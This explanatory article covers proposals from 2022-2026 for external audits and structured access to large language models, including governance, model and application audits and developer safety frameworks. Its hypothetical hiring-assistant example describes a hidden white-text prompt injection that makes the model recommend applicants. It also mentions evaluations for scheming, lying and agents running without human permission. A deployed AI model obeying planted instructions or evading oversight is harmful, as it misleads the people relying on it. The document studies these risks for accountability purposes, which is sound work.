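# Third-party audits and structured access for large language models: the proposals of 2022 and 2023 and what became of them

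## Why outside checks on language models became an issue in 2022

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. By 2022 only a few organisations could afford to train the largest models, but many other firms were building products on them. The organisations that trained the models also decided who else could examine them. In 2022 and 2023 researchers, companies and governments proposed ways for outsiders to check the models, mainly through audits and controlled access for researchers.

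The proposals divide the work among developers, external evaluators and governments, and most of the disagreement is about which of them should do what. Developers train the models and know most about them. External evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's practices, whether or not the work counts as an audit. Governments can write the rules, and they can run their own tests or leave testing to others.

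### One model, many products

To train a language model, a developer has it repeatedly predict what comes next in a very large collection of text and uses the errors to adjust its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller set of examples to fit it to a particular task or manner of answering.

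Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and does little for the public until somebody builds on it. Large language models were their main example, though the term also covers models of images. They described five stages: creating data, curating it into a dataset, training the model, adapting it to a use, and deploying the product. One company may handle all five stages, or a different organisation may handle each.

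Suppose a start-up adapts a large company's model to advise tenants on housing law, and the product invents a statute. The start-up chose the use, but it did not pick the training data and may never have seen the weights. The developer knows the model well but knows nothing about the tenants. It isn't obvious which company should have caught the error, or whether either could have caught it alone. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that every product built on a flawed model inherits its flaws, which is a reason to test the model itself. They also noted that a model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable if the firm adapting it takes precautions, and nobody can judge those precautions by examining the model. Researchers were also split on the ethics. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that about half of researchers in the field thought developers should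 be held responsible for the misuse of a system they had publicly released.

How much an outsider can test depends on the access the developer gives. Some developers let people download the model's weights, while others keep the model on their own servers and offer an API, an interface through which software sends in text and gets text back. Either way, an outsider can run an evaluation, which means giving the model a set of tasks or questions and scoring its answers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset.

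### What makes a check an audit

An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result. It may draw on evaluations and red teaming, but it also needs a standard to judge the evidence against. AI auditors had no equivalent of the federal standard used to audit organic food. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that the field had no settled techniques or best practices for auditing, and Bommasani and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers did not agree on when a foundation model is safe to release.

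*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) classifies AI audits in the conventional way, by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as a corporate AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner examines the product or hires someone to do so. For example, a public agency might check a system for bias as part of buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines the product. The paper gives two examples of third-party audits. Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess how its entry into Myanmar affected human rights. The US Food and Drug Administration examines medical AI tools before they reach the market.

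Facebook chose its own assessor, which a medical device maker regulated by the Food and Drug Administration cannot do. Raji and colleagues therefore distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company under examination, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. A consultant hired by a developer can carry out what many would call a third-party audit and still count as internal. Other writers treat "third-party" and "external" as synonyms. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define third-party auditing as the work of an "external and independent auditor". Readers therefore learn rather little from the news that a model has passed a third-party audit unless they also know who picked the auditor, who paid and who controlled publication. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring-software firm HireVue, which hired a consultancy to audit it and controlled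 the public's access to the findings.

Raji and colleagues argue, mostly from cases, against leaving the checking to developers, even though developers know their systems best. By their account, Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Government testers had also missed problems. The US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It did so in 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Journalists, academics and campaigners had produced much of the evidence of harm from algorithms, although by convention their work does not count as auditing. None of these examples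 involves an audit of a language model, and facial recognition is a much narrower thing to test, but they give some reason to doubt that insiders or officials would find every problem without outside help.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Until 2019, developers mostly published their language models. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the first version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It looked for misuse between releases and found little.

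OpenAI also gave a few outside groups access. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a model, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on ways to detect the model's output. The partners signed a legal agreement with OpenAI, used the larger models through a secure interface, or both. Solaiman and colleagues mention extensive negotiation over the terms. External evaluation of language models by arrangement with the developer therefore dates back at least to these partnerships, in which the developer chose the evaluators. Withholding the weights also had limits, because students replicated GPT-2 independently, and one group published its version partly to show that it could be done.

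With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing weights and offered an API instead. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons in June of that year: the income would pay for research, most organisations could not run so large a model themselves, and the company could cut off a customer who misused an API but could not recall a published model. It reviewed every proposed application before it went live. Academics could apply for a separate access programme, and tens of thousands did. OpenAI began with what it called a very limited number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, later made the general case for "structared access", which lets outsiders use and study a model without handing it over. Bommasani and colleagues were less happy about the trend. Machine learning had become more open over the previous decade,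 with researchers routinely publishing code and data, and they thought foundation models were starting to reverse that.

In 2022 two organisations released models as big as GPT-3 on quite different terms. Meta released the first, OPT-175B, on 3 May. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argues that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how such models work and so from fixing their faults. Joelle Pineau, a senior Meta researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that such models should be scrutinised "by community researchers, not inside closed research labs." But Meta licensed the model for non-commercial research only and screened each request by hand, favouring applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. Less than three months after the release, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's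 OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access and 668, about one in seven, had received it.

BLOOM followed on 12 July. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries had built it in a project called BigScience, with a French public grant of computing time worth an estimated €3 million. Anyone who accepted its licence terms could download it, and Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) invited researchers to study its behaviour down to its "deepest internal operations". But few university groups own the rack of specialised processors needed to run a model of 176 billion parameters.

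By the summer of 2022 there were three models of almost the same size, and an outsider could query one, apply for access to another and download the third. Other developers offered no access. Solaiman describes a gradient of six levels of openness: fully closed, staged, hosted (people use the model through a web page or app), API, downloadable and fully open. She places Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, at the closed end, as only DeepMind's own staff could study it. More openness makes audits and independent research easier but misuse harder to control. She found that the large companies had become more closed since GPT-2, particularly with their more powerful models. Each developer decided for itself how much access to give, and no standards body was involved.

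Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as an "early demo of what's possible", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. It was a fine-tuned relative of GPT-3, available on a free web page. OpenAI (2022) warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions. The company asked users to report bad outputs and offered a prize of up to $500 in API credits for the best feedback. A great many people became informal testers, but they had only black-box access, meaning that they could see the model's inputs and outputs and nothing else, and OpenAI decided what to do with their reports.

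### Early calls for audits

People had been asking for more formal checks since before GPT-3. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by contributors from thirty institutions, including OpenAI and Google, noted that dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the organisations followed them. The report called for developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. It compared this to air travel, where passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions behind an aircraft rather than the manufacturer's advertising about safety.

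In this scheme, auditing is a way around secrecy. A developer may have good reasons not to publish its trade secrets, personal data or a system that others could misuse, but it can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can examine the private material under secure conditions and tell the public whether the developer's claims are accurate. The report lists four forms this might take: an independent body with government power behind it, a set of agencies wholly within government, one or more private expert organisations, or an internal audit whose results the company discloses. The last is a first-party audit with published results, and it seems unlikely to solve the incentive problem that the report itself raises about self-assessment.

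Still, the first of the report's ten recommendations was modest. It asked a coalition of interested parties to set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The report left open who would pay, naming the audited companies, the large firms in the industry and taxpayers as candidates. It expressed doubt that licensing auditors was feasible across so varied a field. It raised, as one option, a "regulatory market", in which government sets the outcomes and private bodies compete to do the detailed oversight. It stated firmly that private audits should complement government regulation and not replace it.

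The Stanford report of 2021 gave auditing less space. Bommasani and colleagues thought that research models should carry warning labels, while models in public use "should be subject to much more rigorous testing and auditing". But they also warned against relying on audits that happen only after a developer has fixed the design and decided to deploy. An auditor who arrives at that point can describe a problem but may be able to do little else about it. The warning bears on whether an auditor should examine the company, the trained model or the finished product, since each can go wrong at a different time.

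In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that efforts like his own company's should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and that at some point it might be important to have an independent review before training began. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, and thought major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size. Altman, the head of a leading developer, was asking for outside checks earlier in the process than most academics had. He did not say who the auditors would be or what would happen after a bad result, but promised more detail later that year. In 2026 OpenAI was urging the US Congress to pass common requirements for testing and independent assessment.

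GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the month after Altman's statement. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. It commits OpenAI to "independent auditing of our technologies" and refers readers to the system card, a companion document on the model's risks, which describes tests that outsiders ran before release. OpenAI also planned to show further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of making those details public.

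## Auditing the company, the model and the application

Altman did not say in February 2023 what an independent auditor should examine. That month four researchers, three of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a detailed proposal for three separate audits, *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. A model audit examines the model after its initial training but before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model.

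Until then, AI auditors had mostly looked at systems with a single job, such as screening job applicants, ranking search results or helping with medical diagnosis. Each of the three audits borrows from an older practice. IT auditors review how a software company works, computer scientists test models, and certifiers check consumer goods before they go on sale. The new parts were mainly the model audit and the idea that each audit should inform the others.

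The researchers reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing, identified what existing procedures lacked for language models, and then looked for the smallest set of audits that would fill those gaps. They also interviewed more than 20 researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They did not test the scheme on a company, so the case for it rests on their reasoning.

### Seven claims

The reasoning starts from seven claims about what an audit of a language model needs if it is to work.

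1. Checking for compliance is not enough. A compliance audit compares a company or system with a fixed standard, and in early 2023 there was hardly any standard for language models. Rules for a single sector did not help much either, because one model could end up in many sectors. Auditors therefore also need risk audits, which ask openly what could go wrong.
2. The auditors must come from outside. Internal auditors see more, but they may collude with the people they audit, and managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. The temptation is greater when capabilities are rising quickly and competitors are close behind.
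3. Developer and auditor must work together. An adversarial auditor, who has no privileged access, can expose harms. Mökander and colleagues are after assurance, and for that the auditor needs expertise and resources that the developer is best placed to provide.
4. Auditors must examine the organisation as well as the technology. Some faults, such as badly chosen training data, arise long before there is a product to test.
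5. Technical audits need new methods. Auditors had learned to test systems that do one thing in a known setting, such as detecting corporate fraud. A general model has no such setting.
6. Audits of the model itself will matter a great deal. Its developer knows little about how customers will use it, so nobody can yet judge its purpose or measure its effects. An auditor can still document its limits, which helps the developer improve it and helps customers avoid harm.
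7. Some auditing must continue after release. Language models can show abilities that nobody expected, and some go on learning from new data. A test before release will miss part of this, and so will an occasional check afterwards.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The case for outside auditors fits the examples that Raji and colleagues had collected a year earlier. The paper cites Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society* for the claim that audits work best when both sides collaborate. It concedes that people may reasonably doubt a collaborating auditor's independence.

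### What each auditor does

The governance auditor starts from the company's documents, premises and staff, and the data and procedures it used in training. The auditor reviews whether the company's management structures and quality controls could catch problems specific to language models, since in-house experts are prone to confirmation bias. The auditor also compiles an audit trail, a chronological record of what the company meant the model to do, which data and design it chose and how it tested the result. Finally, the auditor maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues show why this matters with an example from image recognition. After researchers found that commercial gender classifiers were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, all the vendors quickly improved their products, which suggests that the cause was poor risk management and not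 a limit of the technology.

The company's managers and directors receive the full report and decide how to respond. Regulators and firms that build on the model may receive selected parts, such as its intended uses and known limits. The public usually sees nothing, which is in tension with the paper's argument that publishing results stops companies from covering them up. If the board ignores the report, the auditor seems to have little recourse.

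Mökander and colleagues call this level of access "white-box", following a scale by Koshiyama and colleagues that runs from public information to everything the developer has. Later writers generally use "white-box" for access to a model's internals, including its weights, which need not involve talking to staff. Such access corresponds roughly to the medium level on the older scale, the level the blueprint gives the model auditor.

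The model auditor can change the model's parameters and inspect its training data and objectives, but has no access to the company's internal processes. Auditing at this stage is difficult because the model does not yet have a specific use. An auditor can examine properties that do not depend on any use, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent, though going through so much text is expensive. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model on many possible uses and combine the results, weighting some more than others. The researchers think this second approach is likely to work better.

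The paper recommends testing properties that bear on a known social or ethical risk, carry over predictably into products, and can be measured with existing tools. It gives four examples. Performance means how well the model does on a range of tasks, often compared with people. Robustness means how well it copes with unusual prompts, deliberate attacks and people unlike those in its training data. Information security means how hard it is to extract training data, which may include names and social security numbers. One metric, called exposure, estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences, but an auditor needs the training data to calculate it. Truthfulness was the hardest to define. The paper suggests TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subject areas that yields a percentage score, but warns that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

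The auditor should also look for gaps and biases in the training data. The report goes to the developer's engineers, who can retrain the model, and to firms that want to build on it. It can also inform the licence, which might rule out uses for which the model is unfit.

Mökander and colleagues recommended measuring performance with GLUE, SuperGLUE and BIG-bench, collections of language tasks that are now outdated. They already noted that models were quickly reaching the top scores on such tests. Evaluators have since turned to dangerous abilities and bad conduct. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of whether a system is good at hacking or biology, and whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for testing whether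 its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme.

An application audit concerns the firm that sells or runs the product, and it has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor asks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and whether it fits the model's permitted uses and known limits. If the purpose is unlawful, it doesn't matter how well the product works. In the impact audit, the auditor looks only at the product's effects on different groups of people and on the environment, whatever its purpose. Before release, this can mean running the product in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates the real one, and trying to foresee harms. After release, somebody has to keep comparing its outputs with the relevant standards. Software can do part of this and raise an alarm when outputs leave a set range. If the effects are unacceptable, the firm must redesign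 the product or withdraw it.

The auditor can do most of this with only the product's inputs and outputs and some public documents. Mökander and colleagues want governance and model audits to be mandatory for every company that develops and distributes language models. They would use application audits more selectively, but want at least a summary of each one to be published.

### A hiring assistant in three audits

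Each audit uses results from the others. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general model, and a software firm uses it to build a hiring assistant that summarises CVs for recruiters and ranks the applicants.

The governance auditor spends a few weeks at the developer. The developer's terms of use forbid customers from letting the model make hiring decisions on its own, but nobody checks whether they comply. The audit trail shows that the training text contained a large number of CVs, nearly all in English. Customer complaints go to the sales team, which doesn't pass them on. The auditor reports all this to the board, and the developer gives the software firm the list of permitted uses and the description of the data.

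The model auditor tests several dozen possible uses, including summarising CVs, and feeds the model pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. Changing the applicant's name makes little difference, but a two-year career gap makes the summary noticeably less favourable. In three summaries out of a hundred, the model adds a qualification the applicant doesn't have. Hiding an instruction to recommend the applicant in white text on a white background often works. The auditor lists all three weaknesses but cannot say whether the effect of career gaps is unlawful discrimination, because that depends on the country and on how recruiters use the summaries.

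If the recruiters are in New York City, the application auditor has an actual law to check against, because the city requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. The auditor finds that recruiters see only the ten highest-ranked applicants, so in practice the model rejects everybody else, which breaches the developer's terms. The software firm changes the product to show all the applicants. The auditor also checks the weaknesses listed in the model report and finds that the firm removes hidden text but has done nothing about invented qualifications. A trial on last year's applications shows no difference between men and women. Six months after release, however, the logs show that people returning from parental leave get interviews half as often as similar applicants without a gap.

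The model report contained signs of this, but only the logs show how much it matters. The software firm sends them to the developer, which can retrain the model and correct its model card, the short public document that describes what a model can and cannot do. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the logs reached an engineer or stayed with the sales team. If they stayed with the sales team, the other two auditors will probably find the same faults again.

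A single organisation does not have to do all of the auditing. Governance auditors need to understand companies, model auditors need to understand machine learning, and the auditor of a hiring product needs to know some employment law. Mökander and colleagues suggest that existing bodies could do some of the work, as the US Food and Drug Administration might for medical devices that contain a language model.

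### Measuring a model that has no fixed use

Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a false dichotomy, since a supply chain can have checks at several stages and developers are responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. In the example, the software firm could hardly have repaired the model's training. But the model auditor found the problem with career gaps only because somebody had included hiring in the list of possible uses, and the weights an auditor gives to different uses are partly guesswork. Their argument shows that a model audit can find faults worth knowing about, but it is much weaker support for the claim that an auditor could declare a general model safe.

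The researchers put more stress on construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. Their main example is truthfulness. A language model picks up regularities in text, and philosophers do not agree on what truth is. The researchers reply that courts settle disputes about truth every day without an agreed philosophical definition, so auditors can also start with workable definitions and improve them. That seems fair, although a court hears the evidence in one case, while a benchmark designer must settle hundreds of answers in advance. The researchers also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

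Two years later, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reported weaknesses in many such tests after 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers included a definition of what was being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that people sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

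The review covers academic papers published up to 2024. Its coding involved some judgement, and two experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Evaluators' own tests of dangerous abilities may be better, but people who work on them are not very confident in them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" and said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds more sources of variance.

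Other risks would remain even if the metrics were perfect. Several definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, and an auditor can measure each of them but has no technical way to choose between them. Developers have to guard against every weakness because an attacker needs to find only one. A model may also put translators and copywriters out of work because it performs well, which Mökander and colleagues regard as a matter for social and political reform. They claim only that audits reveal hidden choices and make them easier to defend in public. They also expect governance audits to become harder to apply if many more organisations can train or publish models. They leave open who should do the auditing and sketch five possible arrangements, from private firms to an international organisation.

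### Which audits are in use

Of the three, the model audit has caught on most clearly, although in a narrower form. METR, a non-profit research group, tests how much frontier models can do on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. Developers still treat such work as optional. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal safety work.

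Application audits have become a small industry. Firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI check companies against standards including New York City's law on hiring software, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). These firms mostly know products built on general models, not the models themselves. METR looks for dangerous autonomy, so an auditor of hiring software would learn little about career gaps or invented qualifications from its reports. The link between the model audit and the application audit therefore seems to be the least developed part of the blueprint.

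Governance audits have changed the most, because auditors can now check companies against their own safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a company will keep the most serious risks from its models at an acceptable level. A developer published the first one in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with one. The frameworks partly make up for the lack of standards that made compliance audits unpromising in early 2023, although each company writes its own.

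Homewood, Schuett and colleagues distinguish two ways of reviewing such a framework. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company follows its framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

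In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses that shows why both questions matter. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The delay was a clear breach but probably harmless. The weak tests were more worrying because they could make a model look less capable than it was, and a reviewer who checked only that the tests had taken place might not notice. Anthropic called the risk low in both cases. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it could do easily because it owns the standard.

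Vague wording is another obstacle. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework as saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which is so weak a commitment that the company can hardly break it. They would prefer it to say when it will consult experts. The Model Republic newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had kept to its framework. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said that certain safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, which it had no robust way to measure. Two critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

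Employees may withhold information from reviewers for fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on a launch, and reviewers may leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The big accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier models, while METR and similar groups know the models but have little experience reviewing compliance. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two.

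The value of such a review would depend heavily on its terms. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review has taken place, which would tell the public almost nothing. In the fullest version, accountants and specialists also interview staff and inspect the company's models and code once a year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

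Some outsiders judge the adequacy of companies' frameworks without being asked. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* reports an assessment in which most companies' frameworks met only 8% to 35% of criteria well established in safety-critical industries. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

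Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which give its own assessment of the overall risk from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises review by at least one "disinterested" outside party as part of its plan for models that can automate AI research. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewer.

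The nearest thing so far to a governance audit across several developers is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the pilot assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model. The companies shared their most capable internal models and confidential information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one that the companies had no right to veto. But the pilot examined only one danger, that AI agents inside a company might start running without human knowledge or permission. Any company could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, and METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

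Later in 2026 developers began to let outsiders work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, whose access is comparable to an employee's and includes contact with staff. In November OpenAI signed up METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that each assessor has a very narrow scope and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI says that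 assessors can ask to speak to others. Mökander and colleagues wanted governance auditors to have privileged access to facilities, documents and personnel, and an auditor who has to ask first would find it harder to learn who is really responsible for what.

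## Structured access in place of publishing the model

An auditor inside a company can ask for documents and interview staff, but everyone else has to work with whatever form of the model the developer offers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers should usually offer a controlled interface rather than a copy of the weights.

### Why withholding part of a model fails

The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A developer can let people use the tool, and limit how they use it, without giving them the file.

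Earlier debates about releasing AI research safely had mostly been about which code, models and other information to publish and which to hold back. Holding some information back works for facts, as when a hospital shares one part of a patient's record and keeps the rest private. It works badly for know-how, because the same instructions serve good and bad ends. Shevlane argues that no amount of information allows a person to achieve only the good ones, because anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it for nearly anything.

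Shevlane's best example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. Anyone who found substitute code online could still run the full chatbot, offensive replies included. Shevlane concedes that users determined enough to look for the code might be more responsible on average, but this is a very crude way of choosing them.

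He has a similar objection to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news because they were worse at writing in general, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it. He therefore classes the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

A developer also can't recall what it has published, as OpenAI had noted in 2020, or stop people from passing it on. That matters because it is hard to foresee what people will do with a new technology. In his summary of the chapter, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are irreversible. A developer that controls the interface can narrow or withdraw access when it discovers a problem. Some evidence suggests that developers need this flexibility. After two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often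 took different forms from those it had feared most.

### Controls on use and on copying

Structured access needs use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering the model or building their own version to escape the use controls. Without these, a user could retrain the model to add an ability that the developer had deliberately left out.

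A developer can control how its language model is used through the software or through the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, but the model would then presumably also be worse at explaining a pharmacy leaflet. It could instead vet its users and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. An access procedure can block one use and allow another that draws on the same knowledge, which is very hard to do by changing the model.

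When a model runs on the user's own computer, the software has to do most of the work. Shevlane describes several ways to protect such a model:

- The developer trains a smaller, simpler model to imitate the original. This hides the original's structure, and the copy is harder to fine-tune.
- The developer adds weights that make no difference to performance until somebody changes them, at which point the model stops working properly.
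- The developer trains the model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key.

A developer could also issue licence keys that expire. But it cannot directly see what people do with a model running locally, and Shevlane calls local deployment "an uphill struggle". Local deployment is sometimes unavoidable. A driverless car, for example, cannot always count on a good internet connection.

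A cloud service lets the developer monitor use, change the rules and block people who break them. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A developer can also limit how many queries each person sends, which makes it harder to steal the model by training a new one on its answers.

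Many people reached GPT-3 through products that other firms had built on it, which gave OpenAI another place to apply controls. OpenAI did not want those firms to offer open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. Shevlane shows how a firm could make one without changing the model's weights. The product adds each user's question to the end of a fixed text that contains a few sample questions and answers. Some of the sample questions are about mathematics, such as what the long side of a triangle is called, and have ordinary answers. Another is about who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the sample answer is a refusal because the question is not about mathematics. The hope is that GPT-3 will follow the pattern and decline other questions unrelated to mathematics.

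The samples make a refusal likely but do not guarantee one. OpenAI could also look at the prompts and notice if the firm was turning its product into a general chatbot. The strength of the cloud approach is that it can combine several imperfect controls. The rules are also easy to change, for better or worse, and OpenAI later released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

Shevlane wanted structured access to give researchers more than a model's answers. A developer could vet proposed modifications to the model and make them itself. It could also let researchers upload a program that analyses the model's internals, run it and send back the results. Smaller developers, including many university labs, might not be able to afford such a service, so he suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities.

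### Who should decide on access

On Solaiman's six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, structured access mostly covers the two middle levels, a hosted web page and an API. Solaiman considers an API favourable because it allows research that the developer can still track. But an API can still reveal information that the developer keeps secret. Outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API, using a testing tool made by EleutherAI, a group that builds open models.

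A single scale also conflates the depth of access with the amount of control. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) separate the questions of what to release, to whom, when and how. They point out that a developer can give researchers access to the weights on computers the developer controls. The researchers can then do work that an ordinary API does not allow, such as developing new fine-tuning methods, while the developer keeps oversight.

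They were more concerned with who answers the four questions, since a single developer that released something dangerous could harm everybody. They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. A developer would announce which models were available and what research it most wanted. Researchers would submit a two- or three-page proposal describing their project's aims, the type of access and computing power it needed, and how they would manage the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal and could question the researchers. The board would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it.

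The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board, but the wider community would know if it did. Liang and colleagues expected that discussion would sometimes change a developer's mind, and that norms would emerge gradually from many particular decisions. This seems plausible for developers that already want outside researchers. A developer that does not want them would risk only embarrassment by overruling the board, and could avoid even that by never announcing its model. The proposal covered only research, so it would not have affected how developers sold their models.

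Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) set out principles it had agreed with Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models. Under these principles, providers should publish rules against misuse and enforce them, for example by filtering content, limiting the rate of queries and approving applications before they go live. They should evaluate their models, document known weaknesses and publicly disclose what they learn about misuse. They should treat the people who review model outputs decently, including by letting them opt out of a task.

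Much of this resembles Shevlane's use controls, but the statement gives outsiders no role in setting or checking them. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive comments but made no specific commitments. Liang also welcomed the principles, but added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

### Does structured access give developers too much power?

One objection to structured access is that a company that profits from selling AI would decide what everyone else may do with it. Solaiman adds that most of the large companies are in Western countries, although people use their models all over the world.

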